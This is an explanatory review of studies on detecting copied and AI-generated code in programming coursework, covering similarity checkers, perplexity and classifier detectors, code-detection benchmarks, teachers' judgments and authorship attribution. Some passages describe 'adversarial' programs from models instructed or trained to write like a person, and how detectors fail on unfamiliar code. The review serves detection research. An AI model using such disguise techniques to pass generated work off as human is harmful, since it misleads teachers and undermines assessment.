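*The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) applied generated solutions to coursework from an introductory Python course for first-year AI students at a Dutch university. The course had the same instructor and the same three assignments in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and in 2024. After cleaning, the dataset contained 1,614 submissions.

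They used JPlag to find each submission's closest match among classmates. For 2024, they also compared each submission with one solution from ChatGPT and one from Gemini, and kept the higher score. The table gives the medians and the share of submissions with a perfect match in the class.

| Assignment | Closest classmate, 2022 | Closest classmate, 2024 | Perfect match, 2022 | Perfect match, 2024 | Closest generated solution, 2024 |
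|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: arithmetic | 0.95 | 1.00 | 48% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 2: functions and files | 1.00 | 0.44 | 61% | 1% | 0.19 |
| 3: classes and objects | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0% | 1% | 0.51 |

Perfect matches on the second assignment almost disappeared. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues suggest that students have moved from copying each other to submitting work that resembles a model's output, though they did not directly measure who used AI and make no claim about causes.

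The figures support only part of this account. Copying between classmates may well have declined on the second assignment, but the 2024 submissions for that assignment were also the least similar to the generated solutions. If the students had switched to ChatGPT, either it gave them code quite different from what it gave the researchers, or they changed the code considerably.

The third assignment fits the account better, because the submissions became more alike and were fairly close to the generated solutions. But part of the increase in similarity may come from class size. The analysis included 143 submissions in 2022 and 275 in 2024, and a student in a larger class has more chances of a close match. The researchers also acknowledge that the scores may have been raised by students who submitted the third assignment in both years, whom they couldn't identify.

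A more serious problem is that Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues did not compare the 2022 submissions with the generated solutions. They left those submissions out because students had written them before ChatGPT existed, but that is also why the submissions would have made a good control group. If the 2022 programs also scored about 0.5 on the third assignment, the 2024 score would be no evidence of AI use. Bashir's study included such a comparison.

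The researchers also counted programs that Python couldn't read because of syntax errors. The share fell from 16% to 11% on the second assignment, which could be due to chance, and showed no clear change on the other two. Models rarely make such errors in short Python programs, so if most of the class had submitted generated code unchanged, the errors should have nearly disappeared. This suggests that most students in the 2024 class didn't have a model write their whole program, though many could still have used one for part of the work.

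### Language models as judges

A teacher can also give two programs to a language model and ask whether one comes from the other. Unlike MOSS, the model might recognise a shared mistake or unusual approach even when the programs have no text in common. But like MOSS, it needs a second program, so it can't catch a newly generated solution unless the teacher also supplies generated solutions for comparison.

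Judging every pair with a model would also take a lot of computation. A class of 250 has 31,125 possible pairs, and the model would have to process each one, whereas MOSS can use its index. The model's answer may also change when the same pair is run again, and its explanation may be wrong. It therefore seems better suited to rechecking pairs that a similarity checker has already flagged, with a person reading both programs before anyone accuses a student.

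### When a match means little

All these comparisons assume that people who work separately will write different programs. On very short tasks, such as the rocket exercise, they often don't. Once a checker ignores variable names, many honest solutions will be almost identical to each other and to anything a model writes.

In Biderman and Raff's table, independent solutions to the body mass index exercise scored 0.87, the same as plagiarized solutions in which the copier had done little more than rename things. No cut-off score could have reliably separated the two groups. Dickey cites a study by Hicks and colleagues in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions to some exercises of about ten lines, although there was no evidence of cheating.

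Comparing submissions with generated solutions is also less reliable for short programs. In Bashir's study, programs that students had written years before ChatGPT resembled ChatGPT's solutions much more closely on exercises of fewer than 16 lines than on longer ones. In the Dutch course, about half of the submissions to the arithmetic assignment perfectly matched a classmate's, both before and after ChatGPT appeared. A tenth of the 2024 submissions were also identical to a generated solution, but the task is so simple that this is weak evidence that a model wrote them.

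Longer programs can cause the same difficulty when they contain a standard algorithm. Dickey's students may take well-known algorithms from a textbook or website if they cite the source. Two of them scored around 60% similarity because both had used the same published method, although the rest of their code was clearly different. The teaching assistant who ran MOSS therefore looked into scores above 30% on most of the harder problems, but often raised the threshold to 40% or 50% when the solutions shared an algorithm.

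If a teacher sets longer tasks with several reasonable solutions, a close match is less likely to be a coincidence. However, a model can also write more solutions that don't resemble any of the teacher's examples.

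## Can a program be recognised as machine-written from its text alone?

A similarity checker needs a second program to compare with the submission. Other detectors take a single program and estimate whether a model wrote it, either from how predictable the code is or from how much it resembles examples of generated code. Some of these detectors are very accurate within one course, but many do worse than random guessing on unfamiliar kinds of code, largely because they flag so many human-written programs.

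### How predictable is the code?

The simplest zero-shot detectors calculate a program's perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to most of its tokens. If the four tokens in `for price in prices` have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.13. If a student calls the variable `gizmo` instead of `price`, and that name has a probability of only 0.05, the perplexity doubles to about 2.26. In a 300-token program, however, the same change would raise the perplexity by less than 1%.

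A detector can flag programs whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Xu and Sheng (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Code Assignments Using Perplexity of Large Language Models*, combined perplexity with "burstiness", meaning how much predictability varies within a program. According to Racovan and colleagues, this worked better on code than GPTZero, a commercial detector designed for prose. However, Xu and Sheng tested it on the output of only one OpenAI model, which is now very old.

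A fixed perplexity threshold is a problem because some assignments have more predictable solutions than others. Everyone's solution to an easy assignment has low perplexity, so a threshold that suits a hard assignment would flag most of the class on an easy one.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a text's log probability under a language model and subtracts the average for many slightly altered copies. A second model makes the copies by rewriting short stretches of the text. Language models tend to generate likely tokens, so most changes to generated text make it noticeably less likely. Changes to human text usually make less difference, because the writer wasn't choosing words by their probability.

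Producing and scoring all those copies takes a lot of computation. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by using the probabilities the model gives to alternative tokens at each position. It compares the log probability of the actual token with the average log probability of tokens drawn at random from the model's predictions. It then adds up the differences and divides the total by the variation expected from chance. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

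Code gives the method fewer points where several tokens are plausible than prose does. Suppose the model had four candidates for a loop's variable name, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but after `for price` it gives `in` a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01.

| Token | Log probability | Average for a random draw | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `in` | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
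| Most likely name | −0.92 | −1.28 | +0.36 |
| Least likely name | −2.30 | −1.28 | −1.02 |

A Python `for` loop must contain `in`, so that token provides almost no information about who wrote the program. The loop variable's name provides some, but much of a program consists of tokens that the syntax requires. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, say that likelihood-based detection methods work less well on code because its syntax is regular. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) similarly argues that code lacks many of the nuances that a detector could use in ordinary language.

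Zero-shot methods also tend to work best when the scoring model is the one that generated the text, but a teacher doesn't know which model a student used.

Early tests on code gave poor results. Racovan and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that existing detectors had accuracies near 0.5, which is about chance level when half of the programs are generated. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) reports an evaluation of eight detectors in computing education, which found that they were less accurate on code than on prose. Those tools are old, but Yu's *Detecting AI-Generated Code in Student Programming Learning Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2026) still describes GPTZero and DetectGPT as missing much of the generated code in C programming.

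### Learning from labelled examples

To train a classifier, researchers collect programs whose origin they know. They can use student submissions from before ChatGPT as the human examples and a model's solutions to the same assignments as the machine-written ones.

In one approach, researchers choose which features of a program the classifier will use, such as the number of blank lines, comments and loops, or how deeply the program nests one structure inside another. They can also count short sequences of words and symbols, giving less weight to those that appear in almost every program. They then train a standard algorithm on these numbers, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. *Whodunit* (2024) used features of coding style to distinguish GPT-4's solutions from human ones on CodeChef, a programming contest site, and reached an F1 of 0.91.

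Some signs of machine writing depend on the course. According to Racovan and colleagues, Denzler and colleagues found "style anomalies", such as unusual spacing or language features that the course had not taught, in 44% of ChatGPT's programs. Racovan's system, Argus, checks C homework for similar signs, such as the keyword `inline`, which programmers use to make functions run faster but which has no benefit in these assignments. Argus gives a feature less weight if many students in the class use it. Students who learned to program before the course may still produce such anomalies without cheating.

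In the other approach, a neural network learns which features to use. A code encoder, such as CodeBERT or UniXcoder, has already learned general patterns from a large collection of programs and turns each new program into a list of numbers. Researchers add a final layer that converts these numbers into a probability that the program is generated, then adjust the whole network using labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The resulting detector may be more accurate than one with hand-picked features, but when it flags a program, the result is harder to explain to the student.

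Longer programs give a classifier more evidence. Chauhan and Nur's detector had a macro-F1 of 0.993 on familiar data when given up to 512 tokens of each program, but 0.946 when given at most 64. The five-line rocket solution from the Finnish course has roughly 50 tokens. The drop in macro-F1 may be larger for complete programs of that length, because a short extract from a long program can still contain distinctive code.

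### Near-perfect scores within one course

Two detectors presented at SIGCSE 2026, a computing education conference, made almost no errors in their own courses. Ramachandra and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, trained classifiers on thousands of C++ submissions from introductory courses and an equal number of generated solutions. Racovan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99.

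The second detector comes from the University of Tokyo. In *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*, Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models on student programs and generated ones, together with explanations written by GPT-4o. The detectors produce a label and a reason for it, and their accuracy is above 99%. Instructors reviewed the explanations and found that they matched the labels. The explanations make a flag easier to check, but even a convincing one may not describe how the detector reached its answer.

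Baek and colleagues also ran their detector on real submissions from past courses. It classified almost none of the 2022 submissions as generated. Those students had little or no access to ChatGPT, so almost every flag would have been a mistake. A low false positive rate on real coursework is stronger evidence than a high score on a dataset that researchers assembled for the purpose.

Students might ask a model for code that looks like a beginner's, which could be harder to recognise than the code researchers get from ordinary prompts. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* describes an earlier CS1 study that tried such requests with ChatGPT. The generated programs still differed structurally from the students' work, and the classifiers were more than 90% accurate.

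The scores may still overstate how well detectors would work in everyday use. Each program in these experiments is labelled as either human-written or machine-written, but a student may combine generated code with their own or change it before submitting it. The Riverside detector was also trained on assignments that stay the same from term to term and on code from only Gemini and OpenAI models, so Racovan and colleagues doubt that other universities could simply adopt it.

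### What happens when the code is unfamiliar

A detector's score can depend heavily on which programs it is tested on. Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) fine-tuned UniXcoder to separate human-written from generated code, using *CoDet-M4*, a dataset of nearly 500,000 programs in C++, Java and Python. Its F1 score was 98.65 out of 100 on familiar kinds of programs, 88.96 on programming languages missing from the training data, and 55.01 on unfamiliar domains. A domain here is a type of code, such as solutions to programming puzzles or software for everyday use.

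A 2026 competition repeated this kind of test with many independent teams. *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a call for participation from the Association for Computational Linguistics, invited researchers to build detectors for three tasks: separating human-written from generated code, identifying which model wrote the code, and recognising code that is hybrid or deliberately made to look human.

*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a training set of 500,000 programs for the first task, of which about 238,000 were human-written and 262,000 generated. All solved algorithmic problems, and about 457,000 were in Python. The test set added five more languages, research code and production software.

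A detector can learn its training data almost perfectly and still fail on unfamiliar languages and domains. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that the F1 of their fine-tuned CodeBERT fell from 0.99 on the training data to 0.35 on them. It still found 88% of the generated programs, but only 22% of the programs it flagged were generated. Khamitov (2026), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, similarly reports that detectors that scored above 0.94 on familiar code scored between 0.24 and 0.41 on unfamiliar code. The best result, 0.67, came from a method based on the style of comments.

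Part of the problem is choosing the threshold for flagging a program as machine-written. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model. Its macro-F1 was 0.48 when they flagged every program with a probability of at least 0.5, and 0.70 when they flagged only those with a probability of 1.0. The higher score placed them tenth of 81 in an unofficial ranking. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) similarly raised their score from 0.47 to 0.56 by adjusting the output, without retraining.

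These adjustments worked because the detectors still tended to give generated programs higher probabilities than human ones, even though the probabilities were too high for almost all programs. A teacher with a new kind of assignment would face the same difficulty. Choosing a better threshold requires labelled programs from that assignment, and a teacher who has enough of them could use them to train a detector for the course.

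Some teams did better, including Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), who scored 0.789 on the official leaderboard, compared with 0.305 for the organisers' CodeBERT baseline. They fine-tuned a language model with only one pass through the training data and balanced the programming languages in the training sample, to keep the model from learning too much about one kind of code.

Chauhan and Nur report a test score of 0.845, but it probably isn't comparable. Skurla and colleagues write that the organisers had not released the correct answers for the official test set, so Chauhan and Nur's detailed results may come from a smaller sample. Their overall accuracy of 0.892 also doesn't fit the results they give for each class. If the results are right, the detector recognised only 76% of human-written programs as human, so it would flag about one submission in four in a course where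 everyone had worked honestly.

In one example of its mistakes, the detector flagged a human-written function as machine-written, apparently because it was short and had no comments. Its entire body was `return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`, which a confident student may write. In another, the detector accepted as human-written a GPT-4 function that added up some numbers and had tutorial-style comments explaining the steps, though a model may write code this way.

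### AICD Bench

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far and draws on many of the same sources. It contains about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages. The generated samples come from 77 models in 11 families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemini. About half of all the samples come from an earlier dataset, *Droid* (Orel, Paul and Gurevych, 2025). Experiments on *Droid* had already shown that existing detectors did not generalise to unfamiliar languages and types of code.

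The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a detector trained on algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++ must separate human from generated code. In the second, it must identify a program's author as either a human or a particular family of models. In the third, it must classify programs as human, generated, hybrid or adversarial. Adversarial programs come from models instructed or trained to write like a person.

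The table gives the macro-F1 of several detectors on a scale from 0 to 100. ModernBERT and DeBERTa are neural encoders. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, used short sequences of words and symbols.

| Detector | Human or generated | Model family | Four types of authorship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 45.7 | 5.7 | 20.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 45.0 | – | – |
| Support vector machine | 43.1 | 5.4 | 21.3 |
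| DeBERTa | 34.1 | 12.1 | 54.7 |
| ModernBERT | 30.6 | 32.8 | 61.7 |

None of these detectors beat random guessing on the first task, even though it sounds like the easiest. The average scores for different kinds of test code, now on a scale from 0 to 1, help explain why.

| Domain | Programming language | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 0.42 |
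| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 0.20 |

The change of domain causes most of the drop in performance, as it did in *CoDet-M4*. When the type of code is unfamiliar, a detector does no better in a programming language it was trained on than in a new one. Orel and colleagues point out that research code often has long explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithmic problems tend to be short with few comments. A detector trained only on such solutions may treat ordinary comments as a sign of AI.

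The averages combine good detectors with very bad ones. For familiar code the standard deviation was 0.30, so some detectors must have scored far above the average of 0.63. The researchers also trained standard models with standard settings, aiming to show that the benchmark was usable rather than to get the best possible results. The 0.63 is therefore a poor guide to how well a carefully built detector can do on familiar code, but the drop to 0.20 is consistent with the competition teams' results.

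Six of the older classifiers were almost certainly not distinguishing between programs at all, since each scored exactly 18.02 on the first task. A detector that flagged every program as generated would get that score if 22% of the test programs were generated. Its precision would be 0.22 and its true positive rate 1, giving an F1 of 0.36 for generated code. Its F1 for human code would be 0, and the average of the two is 0.18. The benchmark's score for always choosing the more common label, 43.83, fits the same split of 78% human and 22% generated.

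### Mistakes that detectors share

Orel and colleagues examined the programs that every detector got wrong. On the first task, all of these were human-written programs that the detectors had labelled as generated. The researchers conclude that detectors recognise generated code well but have difficulty with the variety of human code.

The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because if the comparison included the six classifiers that flagged everything, no generated program could have gone unflagged. The second half still matters. The neural detectors and the older classifiers all flagged some of the same human-written programs, so a teacher can't treat agreement among several detectors as independent confirmation.

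The researchers read these programs and found no consistent signs of AI, such as wordy comments, repetition or unusual names. The programs seem to have been ordinary human code of a type missing from the training data. When they analysed which parts of a program most influenced the neural detectors, the researchers found that small details could lead the detectors to wrongly label unfamiliar code as generated. These details included the word `summary`, the name `TreeNode` and the two slashes that begin a comment in several languages.

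Detectors can do much better on human code when the training data covers more kinds of it. The training set for the second task included all nine languages, and ModernBERT correctly identified 99.6% of human programs. The same type of encoder scored only 30.6 on the first task. The second task was much harder in other respects because the detector also had to name the model family.

### Hybrid and disguised programs

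ModernBERT had the best overall score on the third task, at 61.7. The table shows how it classified programs of each type, to the nearest per cent.

| Actual author | Labelled human | Labelled generated | Labelled hybrid | Labelled adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 77 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Generated | 3 | 78 | 13 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 58 | 39 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 7 | 19 | 2 | 72 |

Almost a quarter of the human-written programs got a label that implies some use of AI. Most of those were labelled hybrid, which could lead to an accusation only in a course that doesn't allow students to get help from a model.

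The detector labelled 58% of hybrid programs as fully generated, so a student who was allowed to have a model improve their own work could look as if they had delegated all of it. This result partly reflects how the researchers defined the hybrid category. Many of the samples were human-written programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten from beginning to end, so most of the final text may have been the model's. The benchmark provides little evidence about how a detector would classify a program in which the student had accepted only a few suggested lines.

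Other studies also found hybrid code difficult. The *CoDet-M4* detector failed on it until the researchers retrained it with hybrid examples. In the competition, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.69 on the task with four types of authorship. On related data, their detector most often confused hybrid code with fully generated code.

ModernBERT misclassified only 7% of the adversarial programs as human-written, but it had been trained on adversarial examples. *Droid* found that most detectors without such training were easy to fool. Adding a small number of adversarial examples to the training data largely fixed this for the types of disguise the researchers tested.

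### Asking a language model directly

A teacher without a trained detector might paste a submission into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. Orel and colleagues tested this with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, on a random 5% of the benchmark.

On the first task, Gemini's macro-F1 was 57.2 when it answered directly and 62.3 when it was prompted to reason step by step, the highest score of any detector in the study. Gemini was not trained on the benchmark's examples, which probably helped because it could not overfit to the features of one kind of code. Gemma did about as well as Gemini when it answered directly, at 58.5, but reasoning lowered its score to 54.9.

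A score of 62.3 is still much too low for judging individual students. Gemini also did poorly at distinguishing all four types of authorship, scoring 28.1 against ModernBERT's 61.7. GPT-4o was also a weak detector in *CoDet-M4*. All three models are old, so current ones might do better, but the results suggest that a model that can write code isn't necessarily good at recognising generated code.

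### Why the course results and the benchmark results can both be true

The Riverside and Tokyo detectors had almost perfect scores, while most detectors in AICD Bench did worse than guessing. These results are compatible because the detectors had different tasks.

Students in a course all work on the same few assignments in one programming language. Most have learned from the same lectures and examples, and they tend to write code in similar ways. A model trained on professional code writes differently. The detector only has to learn to distinguish the class's solutions from a model's solutions to the same assignments, and these conditions are almost the same for the following year's submissions.

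*AICD Bench* tests whether what a detector has learned applies to generated code in general. For example, a detector trained on short algorithmic solutions must classify a web application or a script from a research project. Features that identified machine-written code in training may now separate one type of code from another, regardless of who wrote it. The *CoDet-M4* and competition results show the same pattern, in which a single detector can score 0.99 on one set of programs and fail on another.

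A teacher's situation is usually closer to the first case, but it can easily shift towards the second if a new assignment or textbook changes what honest solutions look like, or if the teacher uses a commercial detector trained on code from elsewhere. A detector's high score at another university is therefore weak evidence of how many honest students it would flag in this class. Teachers can check this directly with submissions from before ChatGPT, as Baek and colleagues did, although a course that has since changed its assignments may no longer have suitable ones.

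AICD Bench also leaves out some of the code that matters most to teachers of beginners. To keep its data clean, it excludes very simple or badly structured programs and any with fewer than six lines, such as the five-line rocket solution. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that their filters remove much of the variety in real human code. Beginners' programs could be easier to recognise, because they contain mistakes and awkward solutions that models rarely produce, or harder, because there are so few ways to write them.

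### Do the results apply to newer models?

The code in these tests came from models that are now old. OpenAI's samples in AICD Bench come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the newest of the other models are from the generation of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a detector would recognise code from the models students are using in late 2026.

Orel and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, *CodeMirage*, in which fine-tuned detectors kept an F1 above 0.80 on code from unfamiliar models. A change of model may therefore harm detection less than a change of domain. However, the detectors in AICD Bench were much worse at identifying a model's family when the model was unfamiliar, with an average macro-F1 of 0.046 compared with 0.149 for familiar models.

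How easily a detector recognises a model's code also depends on how the model was trained. When ModernBERT classified programs by model family, it labelled fewer than 1% of the OpenAI programs as human-written, but 48% of those from StarCoder. StarCoder was trained mainly on human-written open-source programs, and several of its versions had no further training to answer users' requests. Those versions may continue code as a person would. Chatbots have had that further training, which seems to give them a more recognisable style.

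A newer chatbot could have a different but equally recognisable style. Unless the provider has watermarked the output, a detector has to be retrained whenever the style changes. A course can do this by generating fresh solutions with current models each term. The features Argus looks for were chosen in a similar way, by running recent models on old assignments. None of these experiments can answer the theoretical question of whether better models must eventually become impossible to recognise.

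### How well do teachers recognise generated code?

Many teachers rely on their own judgment. One instructor in *Editrail* (2026) thought generated code was "often too beautiful and concise" compared with students' work. Others in the study noticed submissions that were unusually advanced or did not match what the course had taught.

In *ChatGPT and Python Programming Homework*, Ellis, Casey and Hill (2024) tested this kind of judgment on an introductory Python course for business students. They mixed 27 student programs from autumn 2022 with nine that ChatGPT had written for the same three assignments. Two of the researchers, who had both taught the course, marked all 36 without knowing who had written them and rated how likely each was to be AI-generated. The team also ran the programs through a detector that OpenAI offered at the time, which could not judge texts shorter than 1,000 characters.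 The table counts a rating of "possibly" or "likely" as a flag.

| | ChatGPT programs flagged | Student programs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| First teacher | 5 of 9 | 4 of 27 |
| Second teacher | 7 of 9 | 1 of 27 |
| OpenAI's detector | 6 of 6 | 4 of 18 |

The second teacher did fairly well, with only one wrong flag out of eight, compared with four out of nine for the first. Both had the advantage of knowing that some of the programs were ChatGPT's, and the sample is too small to give reliable error rates for teachers in general.

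One assignment was also unusually easy to judge. Students had to draw a stop sign, but the most important part of the instructions was a picture, which ChatGPT could not see. Its three programs drew the sign incorrectly, and both teachers flagged all of them. On the other two assignments, one teacher found only two of ChatGPT's six programs and the other found four. Current chatbots can read images, so teachers could no longer rely on that clue.

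Both teachers wrongly flagged the same student's attempt at a drawing program as machine-written, and one of them wrote, "Everything about it just screams ChatGPT to me." The student had used fairly advanced techniques but misunderstood the assignment. OpenAI's detector rated that program very unlikely to be generated, but it flagged two other students' work on the same assignment. It also rated the teachers' own model answers to two of the three assignments as possibly generated.

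Ellis and colleagues recommend that teachers generate a few solutions themselves before they start marking, so they know what to look for. Two of ChatGPT's programs for the last assignment contained the line `if __name__ == "__main__"`, which is common in Python but had not been taught in the course. Once the teachers noticed it, they could easily spot it again. But it is also one of the first things a student might pick up from an online tutorial.

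## Can software tell whether a particular student wrote the code?

A detector that only separates human-written code from generated code will accept a program that a student bought from a freelancer. Authorship attribution tries to infer from a program's style which person or model wrote it. If a submission looks very different from a student's earlier work, someone else may have written it, whether a friend, a freelancer or a language model. Attribution is the only method based solely on the program's text that covers all these cases. It works very well on code by experienced programmers, but recent tests on student coursework have had poor results.

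### How software profiles a programmer

Two people might add up a list of prices like this:

```python
i = 0
t = 0
while i < len(prices):
    t = t + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

```python
# Add up the prices
total_price = 0
for price in prices:
    total_price += price
```

Code stylometry turns such differences into numbers. Layout features describe spacing, such as the share of blank lines or whether the author indents with tabs. Lexical features count words and symbols, including variable names, keywords and comments. Syntactic features come from the program's syntax tree, which shows how its constructs are nested. In the first version, a `while` loop contains a comparison and two assignments, and software can count pairs such as "loop, comparison". Renaming variables or changing the spacing would not affect these counts.

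Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, combined all three kinds of feature and made the method work on a large scale. The largest earlier experiment had reached 67% accuracy with 46 programmers. The 2015 study used solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone gets the same problems, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing what each program does.

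Each contestant contributed nine programs, averaging 70 lines. The researchers trained a random forest on eight programs from each contestant and used it to identify who wrote the ninth. It was right 98% of the time with 250 candidates and about 93% of the time with 1,600. When the 250 candidates had all solved the same nine problems, accuracy was 95%. Of about 120,000 features, 928 proved useful. Nearly half of those were syntactic, and only 1% concerned layout.

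A teacher usually wants to know whether the student who submitted a program wrote it, a problem researchers call verification. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on eight programs by one contestant and eight by other people. They then tested it on six new programs by the contestant and six by an outsider whose code was not in the training data. Over 80 repetitions with different people, the classifier correctly identified all the contestants' programs, but it also attributed about 18% of the outsiders' programs to the contestants.

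With those results, an instructor would catch four out of five outsourced programs without accusing any honest student. But in the same paper, less skilled programmers were harder to tell apart. Among contestants who had solved 14 problems, the classifier identified 99% of authors from the seven harder problems and 96% from the seven easier ones. Among contestants who had solved only seven easy problems, it identified 91%. All of them could already program well enough to enter a contest, so the classifier may do worse on beginners.

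### Language models as judges of style

A classifier needs training on each new group of authors, but a general-purpose language model can compare two programs without that training. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 200 pairs of C++ contest programs, asking whether the same person had written both. Half of the pairs shared an author. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 89%. All eight models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests that current models may do better.

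The accuracy figure doesn't show how often honest students would be flagged, which is the error that matters most to a teacher. With its most accurate prompt, GPT-4o correctly separated 98 of the 100 pairs by different people, but it misclassified 21 of the 100 pairs by the same person as the work of two people. Suppose a teacher used it to compare each submission in a class of 200 with one earlier program by the same student, and 40 of the students had outsourced their work. At these rates, it would flag about 39 of those 40, along with 34 of the 160 honest students. Gemini's errors were split more evenly between the two types of pairs, but it would still flag 12% of honest students.

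Choi and colleagues also asked the models to pick a program's author from a long list. They ran this as a tournament because hundreds of programs don't fit into one request. The model saw up to 12 candidates at a time, with one sample program each, and chose the closest match for the next round. With 500 C++ authors from GitHub, both models picked the right person about 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. With 686 Java authors, GPT-4o scored 69% and Gemini 50%. Each answer cost around US$1.50.

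These results are impressive for a single sample per author. However, some of an author's files may have come from the same project, in which case shared names and libraries could have helped identify the author as much as personal style did.

Short programs are much harder to attribute. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), Dipongkor, Yao and Moran fine-tuned seven code models on programs by 463 developers. The models scored 96% on average on five datasets from contests and GitHub. On a sixth dataset, of short solutions by 198 people from the practice site LeetCode, the average was 67% and the best model reached 74%.

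That model identified the right author for 50% of programs with up to 50 tokens, 73% of those with 101 to 200, and 82% of those with 501 to 1,000. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens, about four times the length of the rocket exercise.

More examples did not necessarily make the models more accurate. They correctly identified who wrote 64% of the LeetCode programs in C++, the most common language, and 94% of those in C#, one of the rarest. Dipongkor and colleagues say this is because the C++ solutions were so similar. For example, most people who solved a puzzle called Power of Two used the same fast method, and the models often mistook one person for another. That is plausible, but only four people in the dataset wrote C#, so the language alone narrowed the choice to those four.

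### Recognising a particular model

Researchers can use the same methods to try to identify which language model wrote a program. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given size, and filled them in to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models solved each task in C. The researchers then fine-tuned part of CodeT5, a model designed for code, to recognise programs by five of them, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The fine-tuned model was right 95.4% of the time, and it could also tell GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

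Comments were the strongest clue. In a program that printed one sentence, GPT-4o included a comment explaining that the next line would print a message, while GPT-4.1 included no comments. Removing all comments lowered the accuracy of another classifier, BERT, from 93% to 85% on the five-model task.

A follow-up study, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025), collected 50,000 programs for web servers, written by 20 models. Its classifier identified the right model 95.8% of the time among five GPT models, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all 20. The classifier remained fairly accurate after software had shortened the variable names and removed the comments, so it must also have used the code's structure.

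In both studies, each model wrote many programs for the same or nearly the same task, which could make the test programs resemble the training programs. Tihanyi and colleagues checked for this with 500 programs for new tasks, and accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. That is good evidence that these models have recognisable styles.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a submission is less promising. *Style, Not Self* (2026) gave models two Python solutions and asked which one they had written. It concludes that surface cues explain their answers, so a "yes" from a chatbot would mean only that the code looks like something it might write.

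### The author who is not on the list

Most of these experiments use a closed list, meaning that the true author is always one of the candidates. This makes the task much easier, because the classifier only has to pick the closest match, however poor. Tihanyi and colleagues' classifier, for example, has 20 possible outputs, all of them language models, so it would attribute a program to a model even if a student had written it alone.

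A teacher rarely has a complete list of possible authors. A contractor's earlier work is not in the course's records, and new models appear every few months. Orel and colleagues argue that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and most detectors in *AICD Bench* were poor at identifying even a model's family.

Choi and colleagues included cases in which the true author was not among the candidates, and told the models they could answer "none". In the Java tests, with three to ten candidates, GPT-4o still named someone in 82% to 91% of these cases, and Gemini in 33% to 57%. When the true author was among the candidates, GPT-4o was almost always right. A teacher who saw only its answers could not tell a correct name from a wrong one.

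Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had more success by rejecting answers with little support. They trained their random forest on 30 contestants and gave it 420 programs by 30 other people. No candidate received as much as 15% of the trees' votes for any of these programs, so a threshold of 15% rejected all 420. The same threshold also rejected four correct answers out of 150 when the author was among the candidates. The right threshold for a class of beginners could be quite different.

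### From contests to coursework

Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, tested the same method on contestants and students. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on Google Code Jam solutions and on coursework from a technical university, then tested it on tasks it had not seen the programmer solve. The table compares its accuracy with random guessing.

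| Programs | Candidates | Correct author named | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contest | 10 | 92.6% | 10% |
| Contest | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.1% |
| Coursework, fixed tasks | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open-ended projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

With 1,000 contestants, the classifier's top ten suggestions included the correct name 88% of the time, but with students, its first choice was no better than a random name from the class register. The result was just as bad for open-ended projects, which gave students more freedom, so a lack of room for personal style in tightly specified exercises does not seem to explain it.

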